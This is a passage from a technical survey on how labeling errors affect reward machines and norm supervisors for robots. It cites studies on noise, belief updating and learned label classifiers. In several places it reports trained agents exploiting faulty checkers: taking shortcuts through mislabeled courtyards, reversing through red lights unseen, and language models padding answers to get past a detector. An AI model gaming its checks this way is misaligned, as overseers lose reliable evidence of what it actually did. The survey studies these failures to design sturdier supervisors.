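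Penalties during training make this worse if the labels are wrong in the same way every time. If ivy hides a courtyard's sign, for example, the labeling function never reports "private" there, so the agent is never penalized for entering. It learns to use that courtyard as a shortcut while avoiding courtyards with visible signs. Larger penalties would not help, because none are applied in the mislabeled courtyard. The agent can learn this without any intention to evade the norm, because the labeling errors let it earn more reward by breaking the norm there.

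In one version of the merchant's map in Neufeld's 2024 experiments, the agent could either enter a dangerous area or avoid it and pass through two other dangerous areas later. It learned to enter the first area, which is sensible if the labels are right, since one violation is better than two. If the labeling function had missed the danger in the two later areas, the same agent would have gone through both, and neither violation would have been recorded.

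Errors that occur at random on each visit can instead make the agent avoid a permitted action. In one version of Neufeld's method, the agent considers only the actions with the highest Q for the penalty signal and uses the task reward only to choose among them. Suppose a false alarm brings a penalty of −1 at a public doorway once during training. With a learning rate of 0.1, the Q for entering falls from 0 to −0.1. Each later visit without an alarm moves this Q a tenth of the way back to 0, but it never gets there. Waiting outside still has a Q of 0, so the trained robot waits. At a false alarm rate of 4.9%, fewer than one in a hundred public doorways would go a hundred training visits without an alarm. A method that weighs the two rewards against each other is less sensitive to such errors, because the reward for a delivery can outweigh a small expected penalty.

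The robot's own movements also influence what the labeling function receives. If the sign is visible from the front but not from the side, an approach from the side brings no penalty, and training will favour it. Something similar happened to language models in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which studies training in which a program checks the model's answers and rewards correct ones. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, even correct ones. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model learned to insert repeated English words that got past the language detector. Training took longer but still succeeded, because both models found a kind of answer that the checker's fault didn't affect. The experiment shows trained systems moving towards inputs that a faulty checker accepts without being told which inputs those are, although the fault it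 tested left correct answers unrewarded and did not involve permissions.

### Noise in the labels of trained agents

Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, measured what happens when labels become unreliable only after training. Their agents used reward machines, the automata that read labels step by step. They trained ten agents in each of two small grid worlds with perfect labels, until every agent succeeded every time. They then used a program that, with a chosen probability, removed one event from the labeling function's output or replaced it with a random one. They tested each agent on 1,000 episodes of at most 500 steps.

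In CookieWorld, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms. The agent has to find the cookie and eat it, but can only see the room it is in. In SymbolWorld, a symbol in the first room, sometimes with an arrow, shows the agent which symbol it has to collect elsewhere.

| Outputs altered | Success in CookieWorld | Success in SymbolWorld |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
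| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

The same noise was far more harmful in CookieWorld than in SymbolWorld. Nodari and Cerutti attribute part of the difference to SymbolWorld's larger number of possible events and more predictable structure. Every failure in SymbolWorld came from collecting the wrong symbol. If noise corrupts the first reading of the instruction, the automaton moves to the state for a different task, and the agent carries out that task even if all later labels are correct. Random noise rarely affects that one reading, which explains the high success rates, but an attacker could target it.

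The experiment used two toy worlds, and its agents had a goal to reach instead of norms to follow. The noise was also purely random, whereas a sign behind ivy produces the same wrong label every day. An agent that keeps learning can adapt to a repeated error like that, as the courtyard example shows. The experiment could not detect this adaptation because its agents had stopped learning before the errors began.

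### Rewards for things that did not happen

More evidence comes from agents that learn from wrong feedback. When the supervisor misses a violation during training, it scores an act too high, as a reward model does when it rewards a robot for a task the robot has not completed. Research on robot training calls this a false positive. A false prohibition corresponds to a false negative, in which the robot does the right thing but gets no reward. The parallel is imperfect because a false reward attracts the agent by itself, whereas a missing penalty only fails to deter it, so some other reward must make the forbidden act attractive.

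*Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) randomly turned some negative rewards into positive ones. The agent's performance fell sharply as the rate of these false positives increased, but false negatives hurt it much less.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied rewards from vision-language models, which are neural networks that process images and text together. The models compared what the agent did with a written instruction and gave more reward the more similar the two were. Huang and colleagues tested two such reward models, Pixl2R and ELLM-, in three difficult games. For comparison, they also trained agents with only the game's own rare rewards and agents with an additional bonus for exploring new situations:

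| Reward | Montezuma | Minigrid | Crafter | Average against the exploration bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game's own reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 | −28% |
| With exploration bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 | – |
| With Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 | −49% |
| With ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 | −41% |

The agents with rewards from vision-language models did worse than agents with no additional reward. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent was supposed to fetch a key and leave the room, it even received rewards for falling off cliffs.

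Part of the problem is how these models measure similarity. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their scores can be close even though the results are very different. Huang and colleagues also negated instructions, as in "do not do this", and the models still gave high scores to agents that did it. That is a serious weakness if such a model is used to check prohibitions.

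Huang and colleagues then built an artificial reward model that had access to the true goals, to separate the two kinds of error. One version failed to reward some of the goals, and the other rewarded all of them but also gave a small reward of 0.1 at places unrelated to the task. The false rewards did more damage than the missing ones. The researchers note that their games have very rare rewards and long tasks, which may exaggerate the effect. Their remedy gives a reward only once, when the similarity exceeds a strict threshold, and discounts instructions that the model marks as fulfilled too often. This improved the average score by 67% with Pixl2R and by 22% with ELLM-, but both got worse in Crafter.

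The vision-language models in that study date from 2021 and 2022, but much stronger models released since then still produce false positives. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed as reward models mainly because the robot learned behaviour that raised their estimate of progress without solving the task. When the paper's own specialised model failed, it was more often because its signal was too weak. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a robot was trained to assemble a nut with rewards from a vision-language model. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

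Many of these errors involve distinctions that a norm may depend on. *Robometer* (2026) found that an earlier reward model, RoboReward, often gave the full five points when the robot handled the wrong object. *RoboReward* (2026), which introduced that model, describes similar mistakes by Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which gave five out of five to a robot that was supposed to put a toy monkey on a towel but was still holding it above the towel, and only two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

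*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) includes more recent models. In one recording, a robot drops a product into the wrong basket. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna still reported increasing progress, and Opus ended at full progress. In another, the robot puts a bottle opener into a drawer and closes it. Most of the models gave credit with the front camera's view but not with only the wrist camera's view, which did not show the opener going in. These are single recordings, so they do not give an error rate. But a supervisor that used such a model to check whether the robot had left a parcel at the right flat could get the wrong answer for the same reasons.

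The same error rate can do more harm in one system than in another. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) tested robots in which one model issues commands and a detector reports when the robot has completed each one. The experimenters falsified 10%, 30% and 50% of the detector's output. At 10% the robots did slightly better. At higher rates false positives reduced performance severely, probably because the commanding model moved on to the next step too early. False negatives reduced it only moderately, but the paper warns that this result may be too optimistic, because the artificial errors were independent and the next check would usually correct them. A real detector may make the same mistake many times in a row.

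One simple countermeasure is to require more confidence before accepting a label. In *VLAW* (2026), a vision-language model judged whether a robot had succeeded, and it answered "yes" too often. The experimenters then accepted a "yes" only if the model gave it a probability above 0.8, which considerably reduced the number of false positives on 40 recordings that people had labeled by hand. A reward model always needs the stricter threshold for "yes". At the doorway, the threshold depends on whether the label permits or forbids entry. The supervisor should require high confidence before it accepts "invited", but it should accept "private" on much weaker evidence.

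## What happens when label errors repeat over time?

A supervisor can check "do not enter a private place without an invitation" against the labels of a single moment. Other norms depend on what happened earlier. Suppose the building's rules require a robot to leave a flat within ten minutes of being asked. At 3:15, the robot may still be in the kitchen if the tenant asked it to leave at 3:08, but not if the tenant asked at 3:04, and the labels for 3:15 don't include the time of the request. The supervisor has to keep a record of earlier events, built from the same error-prone labels.

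### An automaton as memory

A finite automaton can serve as the memory. It has a fixed list of states and moves between them according to the labels at each step. For the ten-minute rule, suppose the labeling function runs once a minute. Twelve states are enough: "no request", ten countdown states from "10 minutes left" to "1 minute left", and "too late". The label "asked" moves the automaton from "no request" to "10 minutes left". Each further minute without the label "outside" moves it to the next countdown state, or from "1 minute left" to "too late". The label "outside" during the countdown returns it to "no request".

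A reward machine is an automaton of this kind that also gives reward. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, define it by a finite set U of states with one initial state, a set F of terminal states that end the task, the list AP of propositions, and two functions:

δ_u: U × 2^AP → U ∪ F

δ_r: U × 2^AP → ℝ

The functions δ_u and δ_r both take the current automaton state and the latest labels. δ_u returns the next state, and δ_r returns the reward for the step. For the ten-minute rule, δ_r could be −1 on the step into "too late" and 0 on every other step.

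Ordinary reinforcement learning assumes that the reward depends only on the current state and action, and a rule about the past breaks this assumption. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a small grid world in which an agent has to fetch coffee and take it to the office. Reaching the office earns a reward of 1 if the agent has already been to the coffee machine and 0 otherwise, although its position is the same in both cases. The assumption holds again if each state is a pair (s, u), where s is the state of the environment and u is the state of the automaton. Q-learning then works as before, with a separate Q-value for each action in each pair.

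### How one error carries forward

Suppose the robot's microphone misses the tenant's request at 3:04. Unless the tenant asks again, the automaton stays in the "no request" state even if every later label is correct, and the supervisor never derives an obligation to leave. If the norm depended only on the present moment, the next correct reading would fix the mistake. The agents in Nodari and Cerutti's SymbolWorld failed in the same way when noise corrupted their first instruction.

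A false "outside" does similar damage. Suppose the position estimate wrongly places the robot in the corridor in 2% of readings, and the robot stays in the kitchen for the whole countdown. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten readings cancels the duty to leave is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If the estimate is instead wrong at every reading in one flat out of fifty and always right in the others, the average error rate is still 2%, but the duty disappears in only 2% of visits. A designer deciding how far to trust the automaton state therefore needs to know both how often the labels are wrong and whether their errors occur together.

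### A partially observable decision problem

Li and colleagues study an agent that has to follow a reward machine without access to the true labels. In place of the labeling function, it has what they call an abstraction model, M. This can be any program that takes the history h of observations and actions and returns a possibly wrong estimate, for example of the labels or the automaton state. During training, the agent receives the true rewards, which the simulator computes from the true labels. After training, it has to act without those rewards.

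They prove that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a Markov decision process in which the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. The hidden state is the pair (s, u), where s is the state of the world and u is the agent's position in the reward machine. The agent may be uncertain about either or both, and the best it can do is act on its whole history.

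The choice of M does not change the optimal behaviour, because M computes its output from the history, which the agent already has. A better sign reader that works on the same camera images can make learning easier, but it cannot make any new policy possible.

Access to the true labels can make a difference, but only if the agent doesn't observe the full state. In the proof, the world is in one of two states with equal probability and never changes. Both states produce the same observation, and each of two actions earns a reward in only one of them. Without labels the agent can only guess and is right half the time, whereas with the true label it knows after one step which action to repeat. The invitation that the tenant phones through to the depot is also a case where the agent doesn't observe the full state and the true label can help.

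### Three ways to track the automaton state

An agent that remembers its whole history could in principle learn the optimal policy directly. In the approach of Li and colleagues, a separate module instead computes a belief about the automaton state, which is a probability for each state in U, and the policy uses both this belief and the history. They compare three ways of computing the belief.

In the simplest method, called Naive, the module feeds the most likely labels into δ_u as if they were true and keeps a single automaton state. It does not track uncertainty about that state, and an error carries into every later step.

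Independent Belief Updating keeps a probability for every automaton state. The new probability of state u is

ũ_t(u) = Σ ũ_{t−1}(u′) · M(h_t)(σ)

where the sum covers all pairs of a previous state u′ and a label set σ for which δ_u(u′, σ) = u. In words, the module adds up all the ways of arriving at u, and weights each by the probability of the previous state times the probability of the labels. Multiplying the two treats the new reading as independent of everything that led to the previous belief.

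Temporal Dependency Modelling predicts the automaton state directly from the whole history. One way to build it is to train a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step, on recorded histories paired with the correct automaton states.

The running example is a mining robot on a small grid that has to dig up at least one piece of gold and bring it to a depot. Four cells contain gold and two contain iron pyrite, which looks similar but is worthless. The robot always knows which cell it is in but cannot reliably tell the metals apart, so for each cell it has only a probability that digging there yields gold. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to one of the pyrite cells.

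If the robot trusts each label, it counts a cell as gold when the probability is at least 0.5. This labels every cell correctly except the one with probability 0.6. After the robot digs there once, its automaton state is "has gold", with no record that the label was uncertain.

Independent updating goes wrong even without a misclassified cell. Suppose the robot digs in a cell to which it assigns 0.3. After one dig, its belief that it has gold is 0.3. If it digs there again, the update adds the chance that the first dig failed and the second succeeded, which gives 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51. After k digs the belief is 1 − 0.7^k:

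| Digs in the same cell | Belief under independent updating | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.30 |

The correct belief stays at 0.3 because the cell either contains gold or doesn't. If the first dig brought up pyrite, the other nine will too. The formula would be right for ten different cells with unrelated contents, but here it counts one piece of evidence ten times.

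Suppose a sign reader assigns a 30% probability that a faded note on the tenant's door says "please come in", and does so for every image. A supervisor that treats each image as a separate, independent chance of an invitation would be 97% sure of one after ten images of the same note, so the robot could obtain permission by waiting. The same error can also restrict the robot. If a radio next door causes the system to assign a 5% probability to "asked to leave" every minute, its belief that someone has asked the robot to leave reaches 95% within an hour.

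The repair is easy in the mining game, because the module can be made to count only the first dig in each cell. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, tested this repair with adjustable errors in the robot's gold estimates. Trusting each label worked while the errors were small but failed as soon as they put one cell on the wrong side of the threshold. Independent updating did poorly overall, usually because the robot kept digging in one cell. Counting each cell once was much more robust. But this repair needs a list of cells, and a robot with a camera never receives exactly the same image twice, so someone or something has to decide which images show the same note.

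### Which methods can be right in principle

Li and colleagues call a method consistent if it always produces the correct belief when paired with some ideal abstraction model. The belief is the probability of each automaton state given the history. All three methods are consistent when the agent observes the full state, because an ideal model can supply perfect labels, but only direct prediction remains consistent when the agent observes just part of the state.

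A method that trusts each label fails because it can output only one automaton state. If the evidence leaves two states equally likely, the method cannot assign each a probability of 0.5, whatever abstraction model it uses.

Independent updating fails because it cannot undo an earlier update when new evidence contradicts it. Suppose an automaton moves to "has trespassed" when the robot crosses a private courtyard, and then stays in that state. The robot crosses a courtyard that is private with probability 0.5, so the belief in "has trespassed" becomes 0.5. It then finds a sign marking the courtyard as a public footpath. The correct belief is now 0, but the automaton cannot leave "has trespassed", so the update can only keep the probability at 0.5 or raise it. Li and colleagues' proof uses an abstract version of this situation.

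Consistency is a weak guarantee. Direct prediction is consistent almost by definition because its ideal model is the correct belief, but a trained network may be far from ideal. All three methods are consistent in the mining game, which counts as fully observable because the robot's cell determines what it digs up, but two of them still fail because the robot's gold estimates are wrong.

### What the agents did

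Li and colleagues (2024) tested the methods in the mining game and in three harder simulations. For comparison, they trained an agent with the true labels and another that had a memory but no information about the reward machine. In the harder simulations, the abstraction models were neural networks trained on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour per task, annotated with the true labels and automaton states. They ran each method eight times.

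In Traffic Light, an agent drives along a road to pick up a package and bring it home. It gets a reward of 1 for each stage, and a penalty when it gets home if it has crossed a red light. Its only camera faces forward, so it cannot see the light when it reverses into the intersection.

In Kitchen, a cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and earns a reward for leaving once the dishes, the stove and the rubbish are done. Each chore has a 1/3 probability of already being done at the start. The robot must be in the kitchen to see which ones are done, and it receives a small penalty for opening the kitchen door and for each chore it does.

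In Colour Matching, a simulated robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour and then drive through a portal.

| Task | Trusts each label | Updates independently | Predicts the automaton state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold mining | digs in the pyrite cell it rates at 0.6, then goes to the depot | digs in the same cells again and again | digs in several different cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
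| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | stays outside the kitchen | enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | learns the task | learns the task | learns the task |

Even an ideal detector would give the same labels as the reversing agent's. The light is red less than half the time, so "no violation" is the most likely label whenever the agent cannot see it. But every resulting error favours the agent, which gets through the intersection faster by moving in the one direction in which it sees nothing. The true penalty reached the agent during training, but only when it got home, and Li and colleagues attribute the behaviour to the method's inability to represent any doubt about the crossing. The agents with a probability for "has run a red light" learned to face the light and wait.

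In Kitchen, the same probabilities were harmful. Outside the kitchen, the model correctly gives each chore a 1/3 chance of being done. Independent updating raises this to 1 − (2/3)^t after t steps. After ten steps, each chore is at 98% and all three together are at about 95%, although the true probability for all three is 1/27, or under 4%. The robot wandered around outside until its belief that the kitchen was clean was close to 1, and it had no reason left to open the door. The agent that trusted each label acted correctly on an inaccurate belief. Each chore was probably not done, so it treated all of them as not done and went in to look.

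All three methods learned Colour Matching, although only direct prediction gave accurate beliefs on recorded random trips. The errors mostly occurred when a car was near the distance at which it counts as touching a pillar, and a trained car could drive closer to be sure. A robot at a doorway can often do the same, for instance by moving to where it can read the sign.

In all four tasks, direct prediction learned about as fast as the agent with the true labels and ended with about as much reward. The agent with only a memory made little progress in any of them. On 100 test episodes per task, direct prediction also gave the true automaton state a higher probability than the other two methods. This is good evidence that modelling the link between repeated readings matters. However, the tasks were small simulations, and on Traffic Light and Kitchen the networks kept learning from true labels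 while the agent trained.

The method needs someone to supply true rewards throughout training and many histories annotated with the correct automaton state. The resulting predictor works for only one reward machine. Li and colleagues add that some automaton steps may occur too rarely in the data for a network to learn them. For norms, this is likely to affect the steps that matter most, such as the one into "too late", because a robot that mostly behaves well produces few examples of them.

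### Learning the automaton as well

In these experiments, the designers wrote the reward machine by hand. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, a method that learns the reward machine from noisy labels. Parać and colleagues introduced the method for grid worlds in 2024, and the new version also handles continuous environments.

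The method needs a probability for each label, and Parac and colleagues obtain it from a simple sensor model. Each proposition has its own detector with a known sensitivity (how often it fires when the proposition is true) and specificity (how often it stays silent when the proposition is false). Bayes' rule combines these with how common the proposition is. In the coffee task, 2 of 108 cells have a coffee machine. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.99 and the detector fires, the probability that the agent has reached a machine is

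(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

A detector that is right 99% of the time is therefore wrong in about a third of its alarms, because coffee machines are rare. The same calculation for the thousand doorways in the last section gives 35.6 reported invitations, of which 16, fewer than half, are real.

The model assumes that each proposition depends only on its own detector, so the probability of a set of labels is the product of the individual probabilities. Glare on a door can break this assumption by hiding both the "private" sign and an invitation taped below it.

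Prob-IRM then works in a loop:

1. The agent acts, and the sensor model gives a probability for every proposition at every step.
2. For each episode, the program draws ten possible versions of what happened, deciding each label at random according to its probability. It marks each version as success, failure or unfinished, which the method assumes the agent knows for certain.
3. ILASP, a program that searches for logical rules to fit examples, looks for the automaton with the lowest total cost. The cost is the length of the rules plus a penalty for each example they do not explain. Versions that come up often carry larger penalties.
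4. The agent trains with this automaton and tracks its state by independent updating. If its beliefs at the end of episodes disagree too much with the known outcomes, ILASP searches again.

ILASP penalizes an automaton for each example it fails to explain but does not reject it, so ILASP can treat a strange episode as a sensor error instead of changing the automaton to fit.

Parac and colleagues tested three tasks in the grid-world office and three in WaterWorld, where an agent must touch drifting coloured balls in a given order. In the main experiments, only the detector for the first required event was noisy (two detectors in one task), and a detection was right with probability 1, 0.9 or 0.8. Prob-IRM ended with performance close to that of agents with a correct handwritten automaton in nearly all cases, though it took longer in the office tasks. The exception was the hardest office task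 at 0.8, where one difficult set of maps lowered the average. An older method that assumes labels are perfect when learning the automaton got much worse with noise.

Performance fell as tasks got longer, because episodes without a single labeling error became rare. With all agents at 0.8, they still did well when they had to visit three places in order, but did worse with four and far worse with five. In the test closest to a real labeling function, Parac and colleagues replaced the artificial detectors in the coffee task with trained classifiers, and neither Prob-IRM nor the handwritten automaton reached the best possible performance.

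Another comparison was between independent updating and a fixed threshold, with detector confidence at 0.8. A threshold of 0.7 worked, but a threshold of 0.9 rejected every detection, so the agent learned nothing. If the label "private" never passed such a threshold, the robot could enter anywhere.

In one test with noise on all the relevant detectors, the learned automaton outperformed the correct handwritten one. With the handwritten automaton, small chances of false detection at each step added up until the belief that the task was complete ended the episode too early. The learned automaton slowed this accumulation. This helps the agent fetch coffee, but the automaton then partly encodes the detectors' faults. Someone who extracted a norm from it would get the rule mixed with corrections for those faults.

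Parac and colleagues acknowledge the double counting that Li and colleagues found. In their example, the agent stays next to the coffee machine, and its belief that it has coffee rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96 without any new information. They report that the double counting had little effect in their experiments. Kitchen shows that the same update rule can make an agent useless when the penalty for waiting is small and there is also a penalty for looking.

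Learning norms as an automaton from experience brings two more problems. First, if the agent can reach the office only by way of the coffee machine, Prob-IRM learns "go to the office" and leaves out the coffee. In the same way, if doors in training open only after the robot has rung, the learned automaton will not contain the duty to ring. Second, ILASP can ignore rare examples, so it may treat a legitimate but rare exception, such as a call from the fire brigade, as noise. To reduce this risk, Parac and colleagues generate extra examples from the previous automaton, but this helps only with rules that the program has already learned.

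### From rewards to norms

Neither study tested a deontic supervisor. Their reward machines describe tasks, and the red light is the closest thing to a prohibition. They contain no permissions or ranked exceptions, and nothing filters the agent's actions. The belief calculations don't depend on these differences, so they also apply to any supervisor that tracks "asked to leave", "invited" or "has trespassed" over time.

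The designer must therefore decide which readings count as new evidence for each label. Ten images of the same note count as one piece of evidence, but if a tenant says "please go" twice, the microphone has two chances to pick up the request. The answer also depends on the source of the error, since a loud fan may drown out both requests.

The supervisor should also keep a record of possible violations. If it stores only the most likely automaton state, the agent benefits from approaching a door from the side where the sign is hidden, just as the car benefited from reversing, and no duty to leave or notify the tenant arises. Storing a probability, such as 0.4 for "has trespassed", would record the uncertainty. But the theorem prover in Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor cannot use probabilities, so the designer still has to decide how the supervisor should treat a value of 0.4.

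Direct prediction is the most accurate method, but it makes rules harder to change. If the building changes the rule from ten minutes to five, an engineer using a supervisor can edit the automaton and keep the labels. A network that predicts the automaton state has to be retrained on visits annotated under the new rule. For Colour Matching, Li and colleagues compromised with a network that first predicts the labels at each step, then combines them with the observations into a belief about the automaton state. After a rule change, the label predictions could be kept, but the part that combines them would need retraining.

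The true rewards are harder to replace. If the penalties were computed from the supervisor's own labels, as in norm-guided reinforcement learning, the reversing car would not receive even its late penalty. Someone who knows what happened, such as the tenant at the doorway, would have to report the violation.

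## Can the labels be learned from data?

Every method for tracking labels over time needs a program that supplies the labels, or at least their probabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines*, Krug and Neider (2026) argue that hand-written labeling functions make reward machines hard to use in common reinforcement learning software. Their machines test the observation directly with formulas, much like those of Olivieri and colleagues. They matched the results of existing reward machine methods, but a short formula over pixel values cannot identify a private doorway.

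For labels such as "private", the remaining option is to learn them. The training signal can come from people who label examples, from the rewards an agent receives, or from a model already trained on a huge collection of images and text.

### Classifiers trained on labeled examples

A classifier takes an observation and returns a probability for each label. People record which labels hold in many observations, and training adjusts the classifier until its probabilities agree with these records. The usual measure of disagreement is the cross-entropy. If the classifier gives a label probability p, the loss is −ln p when the label holds and −ln(1 − p) when it doesn't. In front of a private flat, a probability of 0.2 for "private" gives a loss of 1.61, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

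Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, put such a classifier in the place of the missing labeling function:

1. They train the classifier on recorded episodes in which every step carries its true labels.
2. A person writes the task as a reward machine over these labels.
3. The agent practises. At each step the classifier labels the new state, and the reward machine uses these labels to update its own state and compute the reward.

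During practice, the agent receives no true labels or rewards, so it depends entirely on the classifier's reading of the task.

They tried this in two simulations. In GeoGrid, the agent moves on a board of 8 by 8 cells with six coloured triangles and circles, and the classifier learned three colours and two shapes from 5,000 episodes of random movement. In DrawerWorld, a robot gripper handles two drawers and three boxes. Random movement almost never opens a drawer, so the researchers steered the gripper by hand for 350 episodes and deliberately handled at most one box in each. They then scored the trained agents with the true labels. The best possible score in these tasks is 1:

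| Task | Average in the recorded episodes | Trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in that order | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Visit all six objects in a required order of colours | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| Visit three colours in order and avoid triangles | −0.84 | 1.00 |
| Find the green box, if necessary in a drawer, and lift it | 0.22 | 0.61 |

The paper reports no accuracy for individual labels, so these scores are only indirect evidence that the classifier labelled correctly. The task was also easy, because the GeoGrid images encode the colour and shape of each cell directly and DrawerWorld supplies positions as numbers. It was also made easier by a hand-written program that produced the training labels, and nobody has such a program for recognising private doorways.

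The experiment supports learning separate labels over learning the verdict. For comparison, Li, Klassen and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each whole task. In DrawerWorld, an agent that practised with this network collected high predicted rewards but almost no true ones. A network trained to output "may enter" in one step could fail in the same way. If "private" and "invited" have separate classifiers, the rules can combine the two labels in situations absent from the training data.

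Writing the rules is easier than recognising when their terms apply. OpenAI's o3 model translated four English task descriptions into correct reward machines in all 20 attempts. GPT-4o succeeded in 15 and got one transition wrong in each of the other five. Neither model needed to see the environment. But a correct rule can still lead to harmful behaviour if the classifier applies its terms wrongly, as the paper warns, and an attacker might design inputs that flip a label.

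More examples don't help when the observation doesn't contain the fact, such as the colour of the light when the car reverses. In the 2024 study of noisy reward machines, Li and colleagues trained classifiers on about 103,000 recorded steps in Traffic Light and 397,000 in Kitchen. They measured precision, the share of reported labels that are true, and recall, the share of true labels that the classifier reports. The most important labels were among the uncertain ones, such as whether the car had run a red light. They kept training the classifiers while the agent learned, to check that the problem persists even with almost unlimited data.

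Rare labels cause a different problem. If 100 of 10,000 recorded steps show the threshold of a private place, a classifier that never outputs "private" is 99% accurate but lets the robot in everywhere. Designers therefore need to measure errors separately for places where the label holds and places where it doesn't. Because a robot may meet too few private doorways on its ordinary rounds, they also need to collect examples on purpose, as the DrawerWorld researchers did with open drawers.

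### Learning labels from rewards

Labeling hundreds of thousands of steps by hand takes a lot of work. *Neural Reward Machines* (Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco, 2024) introduced a method that needs no labeled examples. It infers the labels from a known rule and the rewards the agent receives. For example, if a task gives a reward of −1 only for stepping on lava, and the agent has just received −1, the cell it stepped on was lava.

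An ordinary automaton is hard to use for this, because it jumps from one state to another. Training a neural network requires knowing whether a slightly higher probability for "lava" would have improved the prediction, and a jump hides that. A neural reward machine therefore keeps a probability for every automaton state:

q_t = Σ_j p_t[j] · (q_{t−1} T_j)

r_t = q_t R

Here p_t[j] is the probability the network gives to label j at step t, the matrix T_j holds the automaton's moves under that label, and q_t is the list of state probabilities. R turns q_t into probabilities for each possible reward.

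Suppose the network receives an image of a lava cell and gives "lava" a probability of 0.2. The machine then predicts a reward of −1 with probability 0.2. The actual reward is −1, so the loss is 1.61, and training raises the network's probability for "lava" on such images. In this simple case, the reward can replace a human label. A reward that arrives only after many steps is much less informative, because any of those steps could have contained the mislabeled image. The update also has the same form as independent belief updating, the method the mining robot used when it kept digging in one cell, so it too treats every reading as new evidence.

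Umili and colleagues trained on one task at a time and needed frequent rewards. Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, instead trained one label network on 10,000 tasks written in temporal logic. The agent gets 1 when it completes a task, −1 when completion becomes impossible, and 0 otherwise. The researchers discarded most episodes in which every reward was 0. They kept those in which the network's labels implied that the task was over, because the absence of a 1 or −1 shows that at least one of those labels was wrong.

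The experiments used two environments. The first is a picture of a grid with a pickaxe, an egg, an apple, a door and lava, which change places in every episode so that the network can't memorise one picture for each label. In the second, FlatWorld, the agent moves freely on a plane with coloured zones. In the grid, the network's labels settled within a million steps, about 5% of the training. In FlatWorld, accuracy passed 95%, though the network had trouble judging whether the agent was close enough to a zone to count as being there.

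The average scores, on a scale from −1 to 1, show how much the remaining errors mattered:

| Task | Learned labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, several sequences in parallel | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Grid, one sequence while avoiding something | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Grid, avoidance with longer sequences than in training | 0.767 | 0.745 |
| FlatWorld, several sequences in parallel | 0.999 | 0.999 |
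| FlatWorld, more parallel sequences than in training | 0.930 | 0.983 |
| FlatWorld, one sequence while avoiding something | −0.008 | 0.002 |

Using learned labels reduced the agent's performance little or not at all, except in the fifth row. The last row suggests that better labels may not be enough. In FlatWorld, the agent failed at avoidance, the task most like obeying a prohibition, even with perfect labels.

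In the grid, the network learned faster from avoidance tasks because each forbidden step brought an immediate −1. Likewise, the robot at the doorway would learn what "private" looks like by entering private places and having someone object. This does no harm in a simulation, where the simulator computes the true reward. In a real building, the robot would have to trespass to learn, and it would wrongly learn that a flat was public if the tenant didn't notice the intrusion.

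Pannacci and colleagues also assume that exactly one label holds at a time. A flat can be private while the robot is invited, so each combination of facts would need its own label, four for these two facts and 1,024 for ten. They use only labels that describe where the agent is, and leave labels with other meanings, such as "invited", to future work.

### Obeying every rule with the wrong concepts

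A network that learns only from rewards can predict every reward correctly and still get the labels wrong. Researchers who combine neural networks with logic call this a reasoning shortcut. It arises when the rules allow more than one labeling.

Suppose the robot visits three kinds of place: flats, shops with an alarm sounding, and libraries. Entering brings a penalty if the place is private or if an alarm is sounding. The robot is never invited in during training. The network has to give each kind of place one of three labels, "private", "alarm" or "neither", which makes 27 labelings. Libraries bring no penalty, so it must label them "neither". For flats and shops, "private" and "alarm" predict the same penalty, so four labelings fit the training data perfectly, but only one is correct.

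After training, the manager adds the exception for invitations, which lifts the ban on private places but not the ban during an alarm. The four labelings now give different results for an invited robot:

| Flat labeled | Shop labeled | Invited to the flat | Invited to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| private | alarm | enters | stays out |
| alarm | private | stays out (wrong) | enters (wrong) |
| private | private | enters | enters (wrong) |
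| alarm | alarm | stays out (wrong) | stays out |

None of the four robots would have had a recorded violation during training, and no test of the original rule could have told them apart. The error appears only when a new rule treats the two labels differently. This undermines one of the main attractions of a separate supervisor, that an engineer can change a norm without changing anything else.

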